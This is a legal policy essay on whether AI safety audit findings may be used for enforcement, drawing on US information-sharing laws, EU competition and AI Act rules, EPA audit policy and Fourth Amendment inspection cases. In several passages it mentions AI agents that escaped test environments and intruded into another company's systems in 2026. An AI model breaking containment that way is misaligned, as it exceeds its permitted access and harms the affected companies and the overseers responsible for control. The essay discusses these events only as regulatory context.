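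AI developers can already use the fifth model, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It encourages companies to share "cyber threat indicators", which are technical signs of an attack, such as a sample of malicious code. The text on GovInfo forbids governments to use indicators shared with the federal government "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity", or to regulate activities that a company carries out under mandatory standards. If a similar clause for audits included the word "lawful", it might not protect a developer that breaks its own framework in Illinois, because doing so is illegal there. The June draft avoided that word but also left out "including an enforcement action", so an enforcer could argue that Congress meant to restrict new rules and not lawsuits.

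The 2015 Act also has exceptions. Governments may use the indicators to inform regulations for information systems, if they do so under authority "specifically relating to the prevention or mitigation of cybersecurity threats" (Justia). State and local governments may also use them for the law-enforcement purposes listed in the Act, which include responding to threats of death or serious harm and prosecuting some crimes, such as espionage and the theft of trade secrets (GovInfo).

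| Model | Who receives the information | What the law restricts | What enforcers or plaintiffs can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports | NASA | Enforcement by the FAA, including leads | Other evidence; reports of accidents and crimes |
| Airline flight data | The airline, which shares data with the FAA | Enforcement by the FAA | Data on criminal or deliberate acts |
| Accident reports | NTSB | Damages suits | Factual reports by investigators |
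| Patient safety work product | Patient safety organization | Subpoenas and use as evidence in most proceedings | Medical records; some evidence of crime |
| Cyber threat indicators | Federal government | Regulation of lawful or mandated activities | Listed law-enforcement and cybersecurity uses |

As of early December 2026 the 2015 Act is in force, but its current extension runs out on 11 December. Congress originally set the Act to end on 30 September 2025, according to the sunset clause on GovInfo. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the defence bill passed by the House would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The June AI draft would also have extended it to 2035.

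Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that renewal of the law is held up in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech. On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader began the procedure for a combined funding bill that might also include the defence bill, but its text was not yet public (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Information that a company shared before a lapse keeps its protection, but a company that shares during a lapse has no such assurance, which makes it hard to ask companies to be candid.

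### Why the models fit compulsory audits poorly

Most of these systems protect people who come forward by choice. Pilots don't have to write to NASA, and hospitals don't have to join a patient safety organization. The state bars the use of their information in enforcement so that they will share what it might otherwise never see. In a compulsory audit, the state needs to offer that protection only for what staff volunteer.

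One federal law both requires companies to report and limits how governments can use the reports. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, companies in sectors such as energy and finance will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for the rule that puts this into effect. The statute generally bars governments from using information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate or penalise that company. If the company fails to report and the government has to subpoena the information, officials may pass it to prosecutors and regulators. Companies therefore have a reason to report beyond the legal requirement.

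That law shows that Congress can protect compulsory disclosures. But a company reporting under it is usually the victim of a crime, and the government wants its help against the attacker. An AI audit examines the company's own conduct, so the same bar would protect the party most likely to be at fault.

AI audits also lack the separation between recipient and enforcer that makes the pilots' system credible. Illinois will send the audit report to the only official who can sue over it. Removing names wouldn't help much, because only a handful of companies train the largest models and most readers could guess which one a detailed report described.

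Finally, auditors need candour from employees, but any fine falls on the company. A pilot who reports a mistake protects his own licence, whereas an AI engineer who tells an auditor about a skipped test risks a fine for her employer and perhaps her job. A use bar removes the fine, which might make her managers more forgiving, but it doesn't stop them from sacking her. The June draft's whistleblower section would protect staff who report violations to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private auditors.

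### A bar for AI audits

A statute that took these problems seriously might contain the following rules, in plain words:

1. No government may use protected audit material to punish the developer or its staff, either as evidence or as a lead. An enforcer who has seen the material must show that its evidence came from somewhere else. Private plaintiffs may not use the material to claim damages.
2. Protected material means the auditor's report and notes, and whatever staff say or write for the auditor. Records that the developer made for any other purpose are not protected, even if the auditor has copies.
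3. The auditor sends the report to a technical agency that cannot bring cases. The agency publishes the lessons but not the report.
4. The bar does not cover crimes, deliberate violations or lies to the auditor. The auditor may refer these to an enforcer.
5. Officials may use anything in the report to order a developer to stop or correct an imminent danger. If a model has harmed an outsider, the developer must tell the victim, who may use its own records in court.
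6. The developer may not punish staff for what they tell the auditor.
7. Material that was protected when the auditor obtained it stays protected if the law expires.

Congress would have to bar the use of audit findings in enforcement, because Illinois can't stop federal prosecutors or the Securities and Exchange Commission from using them. Illinois would also have to give up publishing the audit report.

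Under these rules, the bar protects the developer if the team forgot to run the test. The technical agency learns of the lapse and can press for the test, but the attorney general needs another source of evidence, such as a whistleblower or the release records. If a manager dropped the test to meet a launch date, the violation was deliberate and the bar no longer applies. The reason for the lapse therefore becomes the most damaging thing staff can reveal, and some may falsely say they forgot. A similar exception works in aviation because pilots seldom fly at the wrong altitude on purpose, but AI companies probably skip tests on purpose more often. Congress could limit the exception to concealment, but the bar would then protect a company that knowingly released an untested model.

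The intrusion is a better case for the bar. Assuming nobody at the developer intended it, staff can explain how the agent got out, and the state can't use their explanation against their employer. The developer must notify the company whose systems the agent entered. That company can check its own server records and sue, although it can't use the auditor's account of why the containment failed. The attorney general could then ask the company for the same records and argue that they came from an independent source. This duty to notify weakens the bar, but failing to tell the victim would be hard to defend.

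The investor messages get no protection because the executives wrote them before the audit and for another purpose. The Securities and Exchange Commission could subpoena them, as it can now. If the executives knowingly misled investors, the auditor's notes about the messages lose their protection, and the auditor may send them to the Commission.

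## The case for limited use

A complete use bar stops every enforcer from using audit findings against a developer, whatever the audit turns up. A legislator who thinks this protects developers too much may still doubt that a safety audit should supply evidence for a privacy case or a shareholder suit. Supporters of limited use would let the state act on audit findings for some purposes but not others. Their position has two main versions.

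Under a same-law rule, officials may use findings to enforce the safety law that required the audit, but no other law. An attorney general could fine a developer for skipping a promised test, but a privacy regulator could not rely on user conversations that the auditor read during the audit. Under a repair-only rule, officials may use findings to make the developer fix a problem, but not to punish it for past conduct.

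The argument for a same-law rule is that legislators give each agency its own powers and attach conditions to them. A tax inspector and a detective can both demand records, but on different grounds and with different safeguards. If either could draw freely on a safety audit, they could avoid those conditions, and developers would fear audits for reasons unrelated to safety. The argument for a repair-only rule is more practical. If an auditor finds that contractors can copy a model's weights, the public mainly needs the company to stop them, and a company that expects an order to fix its access controls has less reason to hide the problem than one that expects a fine.

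European law has applied a same-law rule to business records since 1962, mostly in cases against cartels.

### Purpose limits in European competition law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can search a company's offices and demand answers when it suspects price-fixing. Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 limits how the Commission may use the information it collects. The parallel clause for the wider European Economic Area, which Law Insider reproduces in *Professional secrecy*, provides that such information "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". The leading judgments interpret a nearly identical rule in the older Regulation 17.

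In October 1983 European Commission officials inspected several companies over a suspected cartel in polypropylene, a plastic, and also found information about possible cartels in PVC and polyethylene. In January 1987 the Commission inspected Dow's Dutch company over those. Dow complained that the Commission was using the 1983 information for a new purpose. In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the Court of Justice agreed that the Commission could not rely on evidence unrelated to the purpose of the inspection that produced it. But Dow lost because the Commission could open a new inquiry to "verify or supplement" what it had happened to learn. European law therefore permits derivative use, which the American rule on pilots' reports forbids.

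*Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992) concerned information passed from one authority to another. The Spanish competition authority accused a banking association and seven banks of breaking Spanish law over their services and commissions. The banks objected that the case rested on what they had told the European Commission in answers to its questions and in a form they had filed to obtain its clearance. The Court of Justice ruled that national authorities could not use either as evidence. They could, however, consider the information when deciding whether to open a case, and then prove the facts with evidence they gathered themselves under national law.

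The Court's reasoning about the form matters for AI. Regulation 17 expressly limited the use of compelled answers but did not mention voluntary filings. The Court protected the filings anyway, because the use of information "must remain within the legal scope of the procedure" that produced it. It added that companies which filed the form gained immunity from fines for conduct after filing, and that national penalties based on the form would undermine that arrangement. This is close to the candour argument for a use bar, but the Court used it to support a much narrower limit, under which the Commission could still fine a company for what it had done before filing.

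Regulation 1/2003 later relaxed the rule among competition authorities. Its Article 12 lets them exchange evidence and use it to apply EU competition law, but only for the subject matter for which one of them collected it.

European law gives separate protection to answers that amount to a confession. The European Commission had sent Orkem, a chemicals company, a questionnaire about a suspected cartel. According to *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, a summary of the 1989 ruling, the Commission could demand facts about meetings and correspondence even if they were incriminating, but it could not force Orkem to admit the infringement that the Commission had to prove. If the same principle applies to AI, officials could require a developer to give the date of every safety test and name whoever approved the release, but not to concede that the release was unlawful. This would do little to protect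 a developer whose logs already show the dates.

The purpose limit has gaps too. According to BAILII's summary of *Postbank v Commission* (1996), an EU court read the limit in light of the Commission's duty to assist national courts, which can allow confidential documents to reach a private lawsuit. The Commission may also use evidence that other agencies gathered. When it fined Pacific Fruit in 2011 over a banana cartel, it relied on documents from the Italian tax authorities, according to Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies*. A developer therefore can't count on a competition authority to refuse evidence because someone else gathered it for another reason. Any protection has to come from the law under which the auditor obtained the evidence.

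### What the EU's AI Act allows

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and it must state the purpose of each request (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The office can also evaluate the model itself, either to assess whether the developer complies with the Act when the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to matter across the EU (European Commission, *Article 92*).

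Under procedural rules adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure when it evaluates the model, as well as any access that the developer's own employees have. Independent experts bound by confidentiality may carry out the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes it harder for the developer to learn the tests, but also harder for it to show that an evaluator went beyond the stated purpose.

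Article 93 covers corrective measures, while Article 101 covers fines. Under the text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, the Commission can request safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the Act, including by refusing access or ignoring a requested measure.

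Evaluation results can almost certainly support such a fine. Article 92 lists checking compliance as one of the reasons for an evaluation, and the procedural rules treat a request for access to a model as a step towards a penalty. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine, and each request for access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A clause on access to the case file also leaves the Commission free to use "information necessary to prove an infringement". The rules do not restrict the Commission's own use of what it finds. Their explicit purpose limit applies to the developer and its advisers, who may use documents from the Commission's file only in that case and related proceedings under the Act.

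A developer would have a better argument if the Commission had asked for access only to investigate systemic risk. Suppose evaluators studying a model's hacking skills discover that its published summary of training data is misleading. The developer could cite *Dow Benelux* to object to a fine based on their report. The Commission could respond by opening a new inquiry and demanding the training records under Article 91. It could also avoid the problem by stating both purposes in its original request.

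It is less clear whether results may go to data-protection or competition authorities. Article 78 of the Act requires confidentiality, and authorities must delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. They may request only data strictly necessary for their powers under the Act, as CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reminded the Commission. But unlike Article 28, which applies to competition cases, Article 78 does not state that authorities may use information only for its original purpose, and it preserves their existing rights to exchange information.

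The Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to submit an audited description of how they profile consumers. It expressly allows officials to use that description to enforce both the Act and the EU's data-protection regulation, according to the text on Better Regulation. Legislators did not write a similar permission into the AI Act. In the Spanish banking case, the Court of Justice held that professional secrecy bars the use of information for another purpose "in the absence of an express provision" allowing it. The same duty of secrecy, now in Article 339 of the EU's main treaty, binds Commission officials who handle AI evaluations.

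A data-protection authority probably could not present an AI Office evaluation as evidence but could treat it as a reason to investigate. It could then demand the same logs from the developer, because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in force, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Competition law raises a harder problem because the Commission, which includes the AI Office, also enforces it. The information might never leave the Commission, and a developer would have to persuade a court that a purpose limit applies between two of the Commission's departments.

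CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to prefer access through an interface over access to weights, and to give developers more time to respond to preliminary findings. The draft rules gave developers at least 14 days, CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and the final rules give at least 21 days. CCIA Europe also wanted the Commission to drop its power to order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, but the Commission kept it. CCIA Europe did not ask for a bar on using evaluation results in enforcement.

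### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Some concerned safety, outside testing and monitoring of models on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, Mondaq reported.

The escapes of summer 2026 then became the main subject. In November the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that her staff had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe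 va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information.

The Commission has therefore not yet had to decide what to do with evaluation results in either case. It is building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

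*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The dispute exposes a weakness of any same-law rule. If the safety law does not cover an escape, findings about the escape fall outside the permitted purpose, and the regulator that knows most about it can't use them to impose a penalty.

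### Penalty discounts for environmental audits

American environmental regulators reduce penalties for self-reported violations, rather than restricting the purposes for which audit findings can be used. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. To qualify for a reduced penalty, a company that finds its own violation must generally report it in writing within 21 days, fix it within 60 days and take steps to prevent another.

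An EPA penalty usually has two parts, one that takes back what the company gained by breaking the law and one that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found the problem through a systematic audit and meets the other conditions, the EPA waives all of the second part. If it meets those conditions but found the problem by chance, the EPA waives 75% of the second part. Suppose a factory saved $400,000 by installing a filter late, and the EPA would normally add $600,000 for seriousness. With the full waiver, the company would pay $400,000 instead of $1 million, so it would lose its profit from the violation but still gain by coming forward.

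The discount does not cover repeat violations or those that caused serious actual harm. The EPA also generally does not recommend criminal charges against a company that qualifies, though individual managers can still face them. The policy only describes how the agency will use its discretion, and it does not stop private citizens from suing under environmental statutes that allow them to.

Many states went further, starting with Oregon in 1993. Some made environmental audit reports privileged, so that regulators and plaintiffs generally could not obtain them or use them in court. Some gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, and some did both. The EPA opposed these laws, arguing that privilege would hide evidence from the public and enforcers and cause litigation over which documents counted as part of an audit. The agency had leverage because states need its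 approval to run many federal environmental programmes and must have adequate enforcement powers to get it. Texas was among the states that narrowed their laws.

A penalty discount lets officials read the evidence and order a clean-up, whereas a privilege can keep them from learning that one is needed. For AI, this is a reason to reduce penalties rather than hide reports. But the EPA's discount excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, so copying the policy would not reduce an Illinois developer's penalty for a lapse that its compulsory auditor discovered. Legislators could instead offer the discount for anything the developer reports before the yearly audit begins, which would give it a reason to search its own logs first.

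### Choices in drafting a limit

A law on limited use has to settle several matters, and a narrow choice on one can undo a generous choice on another.

| Choice | Narrow protection | Wide protection |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Violations of laws unrelated to safety | Safety violations too, unless deliberate |
| Agencies | Only the agency that receives the report | All government agencies, and private plaintiffs |
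| Type of case | Civil penalties | Civil penalties and criminal charges |
| Leads | Officials may follow them | Officials must show an independent source |
| Duration | A few years, or until the developer misses a repair deadline | Permanent |
| Imminent danger | Officials may use findings for any purpose | Officials may use findings only to stop or correct the danger |

Which agencies the limit binds probably matters most. If it binds only the attorney general, a developer's lawyers will worry about anyone the attorney general might forward the report to. Even a federal statute that bound every American agency would not bind the AI Office. Virkkunen noted that several US states were already investigating the same incidents as her staff.

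An engineer interviewed by a safety auditor is likely to fear prosecution far more than a fine that her employer would pay. A rule that bars civil penalties but allows criminal charges, because crimes are more serious, therefore gives the least protection to the people whose candour the auditor needs. Congress could deal with this by protecting what employees tell the auditor from use against them personally, while leaving the company's records open to prosecutors.

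Short-term protection for audit findings has a similar flaw. If it ends after two years and the Securities and Exchange Commission has five years to sue, the Commission can wait for it to expire. Protection that lasts only as long as the developer keeps to a repair schedule is easier to defend, because the developer controls whether it continues.

Someone has to decide when the exception for imminent danger applies. An agency that could invoke it without giving reasons could use it to escape the limit entirely. A court could review the decision afterwards, which would let officials act at once but bar them from using the findings for punishment if the danger turned out to be an excuse.

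### Two limits applied to the three findings

Suppose Congress has enacted one of two laws. The same-law rule follows the European cases, so other agencies may use findings as leads but not as evidence. The repair-only rule lets officials order corrections, but they may fine a developer only if it fails to make them. Under either law, the auditor again finds the skipped test, the intrusion and the investor messages.

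Under the same-law rule, the Illinois attorney general can still use the audit report to seek a penalty for the skipped test. Under the repair-only rule, the attorney general would order the developer to run the test, perhaps within 30 days, and could seek a penalty only if the developer missed the deadline. If skipping the test let the developer release its model six weeks early, the developer would keep the extra revenue. Congress could provide for recovering that gain, as the EPA does.

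Under the same-law rule, the attorney general could use the auditor's account to seek a penalty if the intrusion broke a promise in the developer's framework. A prosecutor considering computer-crime charges could not present that account in court but could ask the victim for its server records, much as the Spanish authorities could gather their own evidence about the banks. Under the repair-only rule, officials could order better containment and require the developer to tell the victim. This would help prevent another intrusion but would not compensate the victim, who would have to sue using its own records.

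The same-law rule can produce odd results, as in the case of the investor messages. If the executives lied about revenue, the messages have nothing to do with safety law, and nobody could use the auditor's notes about them as evidence. If the executives falsely claimed to have followed the safety framework, the attorney general could use the notes to seek up to $1 million under the Illinois Act, but the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use them in a fraud case that might be worth far more. The commission could still subpoena the original messages from the company, so the rule would barely hinder the commission as long as the messages survived.

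A repair-only rule is poorly suited to the messages. Officials could order the company to correct what it told investors, but anyone who had already bought shares at an inflated price would get nothing. Congress would probably exclude fraud from the rule, which would leave the auditor's notes available to the Commission, as they are now.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of a same-law rule can argue that making a second agency gather its own evidence preserves the safeguards on that agency's powers. People who want full use of findings can object that when an auditor has already read proof of fraud, making another agency find the same messages wastes money and gives the company time to destroy them. Supporters can shorten the second search by requiring the developer to preserve every record the auditor has seen. The objection is then mostly about cost, except where the only evidence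 is something an employee told the auditor.

Their objection to the repair-only rule is stronger. If a company caught by an auditor pays nothing and only has to do what it should have done earlier, it has little reason to comply in the first place. Taking back the company's gains helps, but not enough, because auditors miss some violations. If they catch half, the company still profits on average. The EPA reserves its penalty discount for violations that companies report themselves and denies it to repeat offenders. A repair-only rule for AI would need similar conditions, so it would cover only first offences.

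A same-law rule could make developers more willing to open user conversations and training records, which auditors need and which lawyers may guard mainly because of privacy and copyright claims. Supporters of a complete bar can object that the rule protects developers against the wrong penalties. An engineer who sees a model behave differently under test worries about safety law, and the attorney general can still use whatever the engineer writes down to enforce that law. This objection is largely right about test logs, and the rule may do little for candour about skipped tests, but it could still give auditors better access to the other records.

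They can also argue that a purpose limit is only as strict as the stated purpose. In *Dow Benelux*, the Court of Justice accepted a Commission inspection order written in "very general terms", though it thought the Commission could have been more precise. An agency is hardly limited if it may describe an audit's purpose as "compliance with applicable law". Legislators could write the permitted purpose into the statute instead of leaving it to the agency, and name the duties that findings may help enforce. They would then have to decide whether to include the duty not to make false statements to investors about safety.

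## What the Fourth Amendment allows

In *Dow Benelux*, the stated purpose of an inspection limited what the European Commission could later use the findings to prove. American courts also consider purpose, but mostly earlier, when they decide whether officials may search without a criminal search warrant.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and it protects companies as well as individuals. Police who want evidence of a crime normally need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to expect such evidence in the place they want to search. A safety inspector usually can't meet that standard, because she wants to check every developer, including those that nobody suspects. Her visit is an administrative search, which the Supreme Court judges by looser rules.

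### From housing inspectors to hotel registers

In the 1960s San Francisco prosecuted a tenant, Roland Camara, for repeatedly refusing to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the city needed a warrant but made it easy to get. The city only had to follow reasonable standards for choosing what to inspect, such as the time since the last visit or the condition of the area, and did not have to suspect Camara's home in particular. In *See v. City of Seattle*, decided with *Camara*, the Court applied the same rule to the owner of a commercial warehouse who had turned away a fire inspector. Judge Hartz recounts *Camara* and reviews all the main precedents in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a federal appeals ruling about dog kennels.

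By that logic, a judge could let an agency inspect an AI developer, even without a tip or an accident, because a year had passed since the last inspection or because the developer's newest model used far more computing power than the one before.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act let federal inspectors search the work areas of almost any business without a warrant. The manager of an electrical and plumbing company refused to admit an inspector, and the Court sided with the company in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It held that the Act gave inspectors nearly unlimited discretion over whom to search and when, and that a warrant would show the owner that a neutral official had approved the visit under a general plan. The government objected that an owner could hide violations while the inspector went to court, but the Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the owner,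 so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

The Court reached a different result for mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), after the operator of some stone quarries refused an inspector who had no warrant. It held that the inspector did not need one. Federal law required at least four inspections a year for underground mines and two for surface mines, and it set out the safety standards, so an operator knew what to expect. If an operator refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The government had to ask a court for an order, which gave the operator a chance to object.

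*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned these rulings into a test. The business must first belong to a closely regulated industry, one with so much regulation that its owners can expect little privacy from inspectors. A warrantless inspection is then reasonable if it meets three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without warrants are necessary to further the regulatory scheme.
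3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to replace a warrant, which means that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits inspectors' discretion.

The junkyard inspection in *Burger* met all of these conditions. Stolen cars pass through junkyards quickly, so police needed to inspect without warning. The statute allowed them to inspect only during business hours, and only the required records, vehicles, and parts.

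In the most recent major case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a Los Angeles law that let police read hotel guest registers on demand. A hotel operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The law failed because it gave operators no precompliance review, a chance to have a neutral decision-maker examine the demand before they face a penalty for refusing. The review does not need to be elaborate. As Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* explains, the Court has never prescribed its exact form, and a review is needed only in the rare cases where an owner objects. The Court also declined to treat hotels as a closely regulated industry. In 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

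### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

If AI development is not closely regulated, inspectors can still enter with an administrative warrant, or demand records and let a judge rule on any objection. But they cannot arrive without a warrant and penalise the developer for refusing to let them in.

The best argument for adding AI to the list comes from *Dewey*. The quarry operator pointed out that federal regulation of quarries was only 15 years old. The Court replied that a test based purely on history would give absurd results, because the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant. Hartz built on this remark in 2024. He listed four factors: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive its regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate it similarly, and whether it would threaten the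 public if left unregulated. He added that a new industry that poses a substantial new threat could qualify without a history of its own.

Frontier developers would find it hard to deny that their models pose a threat. Their own safety frameworks describe how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, and their agents broke out of test environments several times in the summer of 2026. In *Patel* the Court gave little weight to the rules on hotels, partly because they resembled the rules on every other business, such as requirements to hold a licence and pay taxes. The Illinois Act avoids that problem because it covers only a few companies.

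The other factors favour the developers. AI has no history of warrantless inspections, and the three existing state laws rely on disclosure and, in Illinois from 2028, on a private auditor. In *Burger*, New York could point to 38 similar state statutes, while Hartz found that only nine states allowed surprise inspections of kennels like the one in his case and thought that too few to put owners on notice. A legislature also cannot solve the problem simply by ordering inspections. Hartz read *Patel* to mean that courts must disregard the challenged inspection rule when they decide whether an industry is closely regulated, since otherwise every such rule would justify itself. So if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its minimum standards for safety frameworks would help show that the industry is closely regulated, but an inspection power added to the bill probably would not.

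Judges also disagree about how much weight to give danger. According to Hartz, three federal appeals courts treat it as one factor among several, while the Eighth Circuit seems to require it. Danger alone is not sufficient under either approach.

A developer could argue that its industry should be defined narrowly. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit considered a rule that made charter fishing boats carry devices that reported their location to the government. The government argued that commercial fishing is closely regulated. The court looked only at charter boats, which take a tiny share of the catch, and held that the general dangers of overfishing did not justify tracking them. An AI company whose models write software but do poorly on biology tests might likewise argue that it is in a different industry from the companies that worry legislators. This argument would be less convincing for a general-purpose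 model, which its developer sells for almost every use.

### What happened to the kennels

The trial in the kennel case shows what evidence a government would need. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at his homestead in Kansas, where state inspectors could arrive without notice and charge him $200 if nobody met them within 30 minutes. The Tenth Circuit (2024) sent his case back to the trial court to decide whether training kennels were closely regulated. In June 2025, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that they were not, and that the inspections would fail the *Burger* test even if they were (animallaw.info's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025) reproduces the decision).

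Some of her reasoning would help an AI regulator. She considered whether kennels were a "new and emerging" industry in 1991, when Kansas began to regulate them, and frontier AI would easily qualify. She also looked for evidence that the law met a real need when it was enacted. The Kansas attorney general's office and livestock commissioner had both opposed regulating boarding kennels because they saw no need for it. A legislature writing an AI inspection law in 2027 could enter the summer's containment failures into the record as evidence of need.

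Her reasoning on necessity is harder for a regulator to answer. Most serious violations at a kennel, such as untreated sores or a leaking roof, can't disappear in half an hour, so inspectors don't need surprise to find them. In Kansas a warrant can take 15 minutes or less, and the state had never asked for one for a routine inspection since gaining the power to in 2012. AI safety lapses are often just as hard to undo, since a developer that skipped a test before release can't go back and run it. But a developer can delete a message or a log in seconds. The Court addressed a similar worry in *Patel*, noting that police could guard a hotel register until a judge ruled. The law could likewise require an AI developer to give a sealed copy of its logs to a neutral party while it contests the demand. That would preserve the evidence without a warrantless search, which makes it difficult to argue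 that such searches are necessary.

Kansas had also required kennel owners to consent to inspections as a condition of getting a licence. Vratil held that the state could not demand this consent when the inspections were unconstitutional. If other courts agree, a consent clause in a federal AI licence would not make unconstitutional inspections lawful. Her order still allowed Kansas to use administrative warrants and to inspect after a complaint, and the state's agriculture department said it was following the order, according to Farm Journal's *Warrantless Searches of Private Homesteads by State Officials Ruled Unconstitutional*.

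### Demands that never end

AI regulators may want a steady supply of logs more than office visits. New York City already has a similar requirement for car services, which must report the time, driver and location of every trip. Wheely, a ride-hailing company that markets itself on privacy, sued, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on 10 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026).

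The judge found that the trade was closely regulated because the city left almost no part of it unregulated and because it posed risks to the public. She also held that companies had precompliance review, since they could challenge the rules in state court before paying any penalty. These details come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely on appeal and disputes both points. The Chamber argues that a long list of ordinary business rules proves little, because almost every modern business has one. It also argues that a company can't usefully ask a judge to review the scope of a demand when the rule already requires every record forever. Wheely (2026) told the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, that its trade is not "intrinsically dangerous".

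Another judge on the same trial court had earlier blocked a New York ordinance that required home-sharing platforms to hand over data about hosts and guests every month. He objected that the ordinance was not tailored at all and worked like serving every company with the same subpoena forever, according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Engelmayer Enjoins on Fourth Amendment Grounds City Law Requiring Homesharing Platforms*.

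Senator Warner's bill would create a standing duty for AI developers to give the National Security Agency access to model weights. McMahon's reasoning could support that duty, because a frontier model may be much more dangerous than a hired car. Under the Chamber's view of precompliance review, a developer would need a real opportunity to argue that the agency did not need a particular model. The bill would be legally safer if it gave developers that object a short hearing. A demand for all of a developer's agent logs would be legally riskier than the bill, because it would resemble the ordinance that the second judge blocked.

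### Evidence of crime found during an inspection

If inspectors enter lawfully and find evidence of a crime, prosecutors can generally use it. In the standard example, police officers inspecting Joseph Burger's junkyard asked for his licence and records, learned he had neither, and copied down serial numbers that led to charges of possessing stolen property. Burger argued that the inspection law was really a way to search for criminals without warrants. The Court disagreed, because the law also served regulatory aims such as tracking stolen parts. It wrote that a state may tackle a problem "both by way of an administrative scheme and through penal sanctions" (quoted by Justia).

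Fire investigations show the limits of this permission. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Court held that evidence of arson that officials find while looking for the cause of a fire is admissible at trial. But an investigator who has probable cause to suspect arson needs a criminal warrant to return for more evidence for a prosecution. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), investigators entered a burned house hours after the firefighters had left, found signs of arson in the basement and then searched the upper floors. The Court suppressed most of what they found. The lead opinion reasoned that the investigators needed an administrative warrant to look for the cause, and a criminal warrant once their main purpose was to find evidence of a crime.

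The Court later struck down two programmes because of their purpose. In *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), it rejected checkpoints where police stopped cars to look for drugs without suspecting any particular driver, because the checkpoints' primary purpose was ordinary crime control. In *Ferguson v. Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested some pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and given positive results to the police, under a policy it had drawn up with police and prosecutors. The Court held the tests unconstitutional because their immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police, even though the hospital's ultimate goal was to use the threat of arrest to push women into treatment.

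Together, these cases suggest that courts examine why officials search, not how they later use what they find. *Edmond* supports this reading directly, since the Court noted that police at a lawful checkpoint may still arrest a driver for an unrelated offence they happen to discover. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) also supports it by repeating the old principle that a search "is good or bad when it starts". The Court was explaining why finding evidence cannot make an illegal search legal, but the same logic suggests that a prosecution months later cannot make a legal inspection illegal.

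*Ferguson* complicates matters because the planned use of the results revealed the purpose of the searches. If an AI safety agency designed its inspections with prosecutors, sent them every report and measured its success in convictions, a developer could argue that the inspections were criminal searches from the beginning. That argument would be weak against an agency that referred two cases in five years. Later use is therefore evidence of how the programme was designed, though one referral proves very little.

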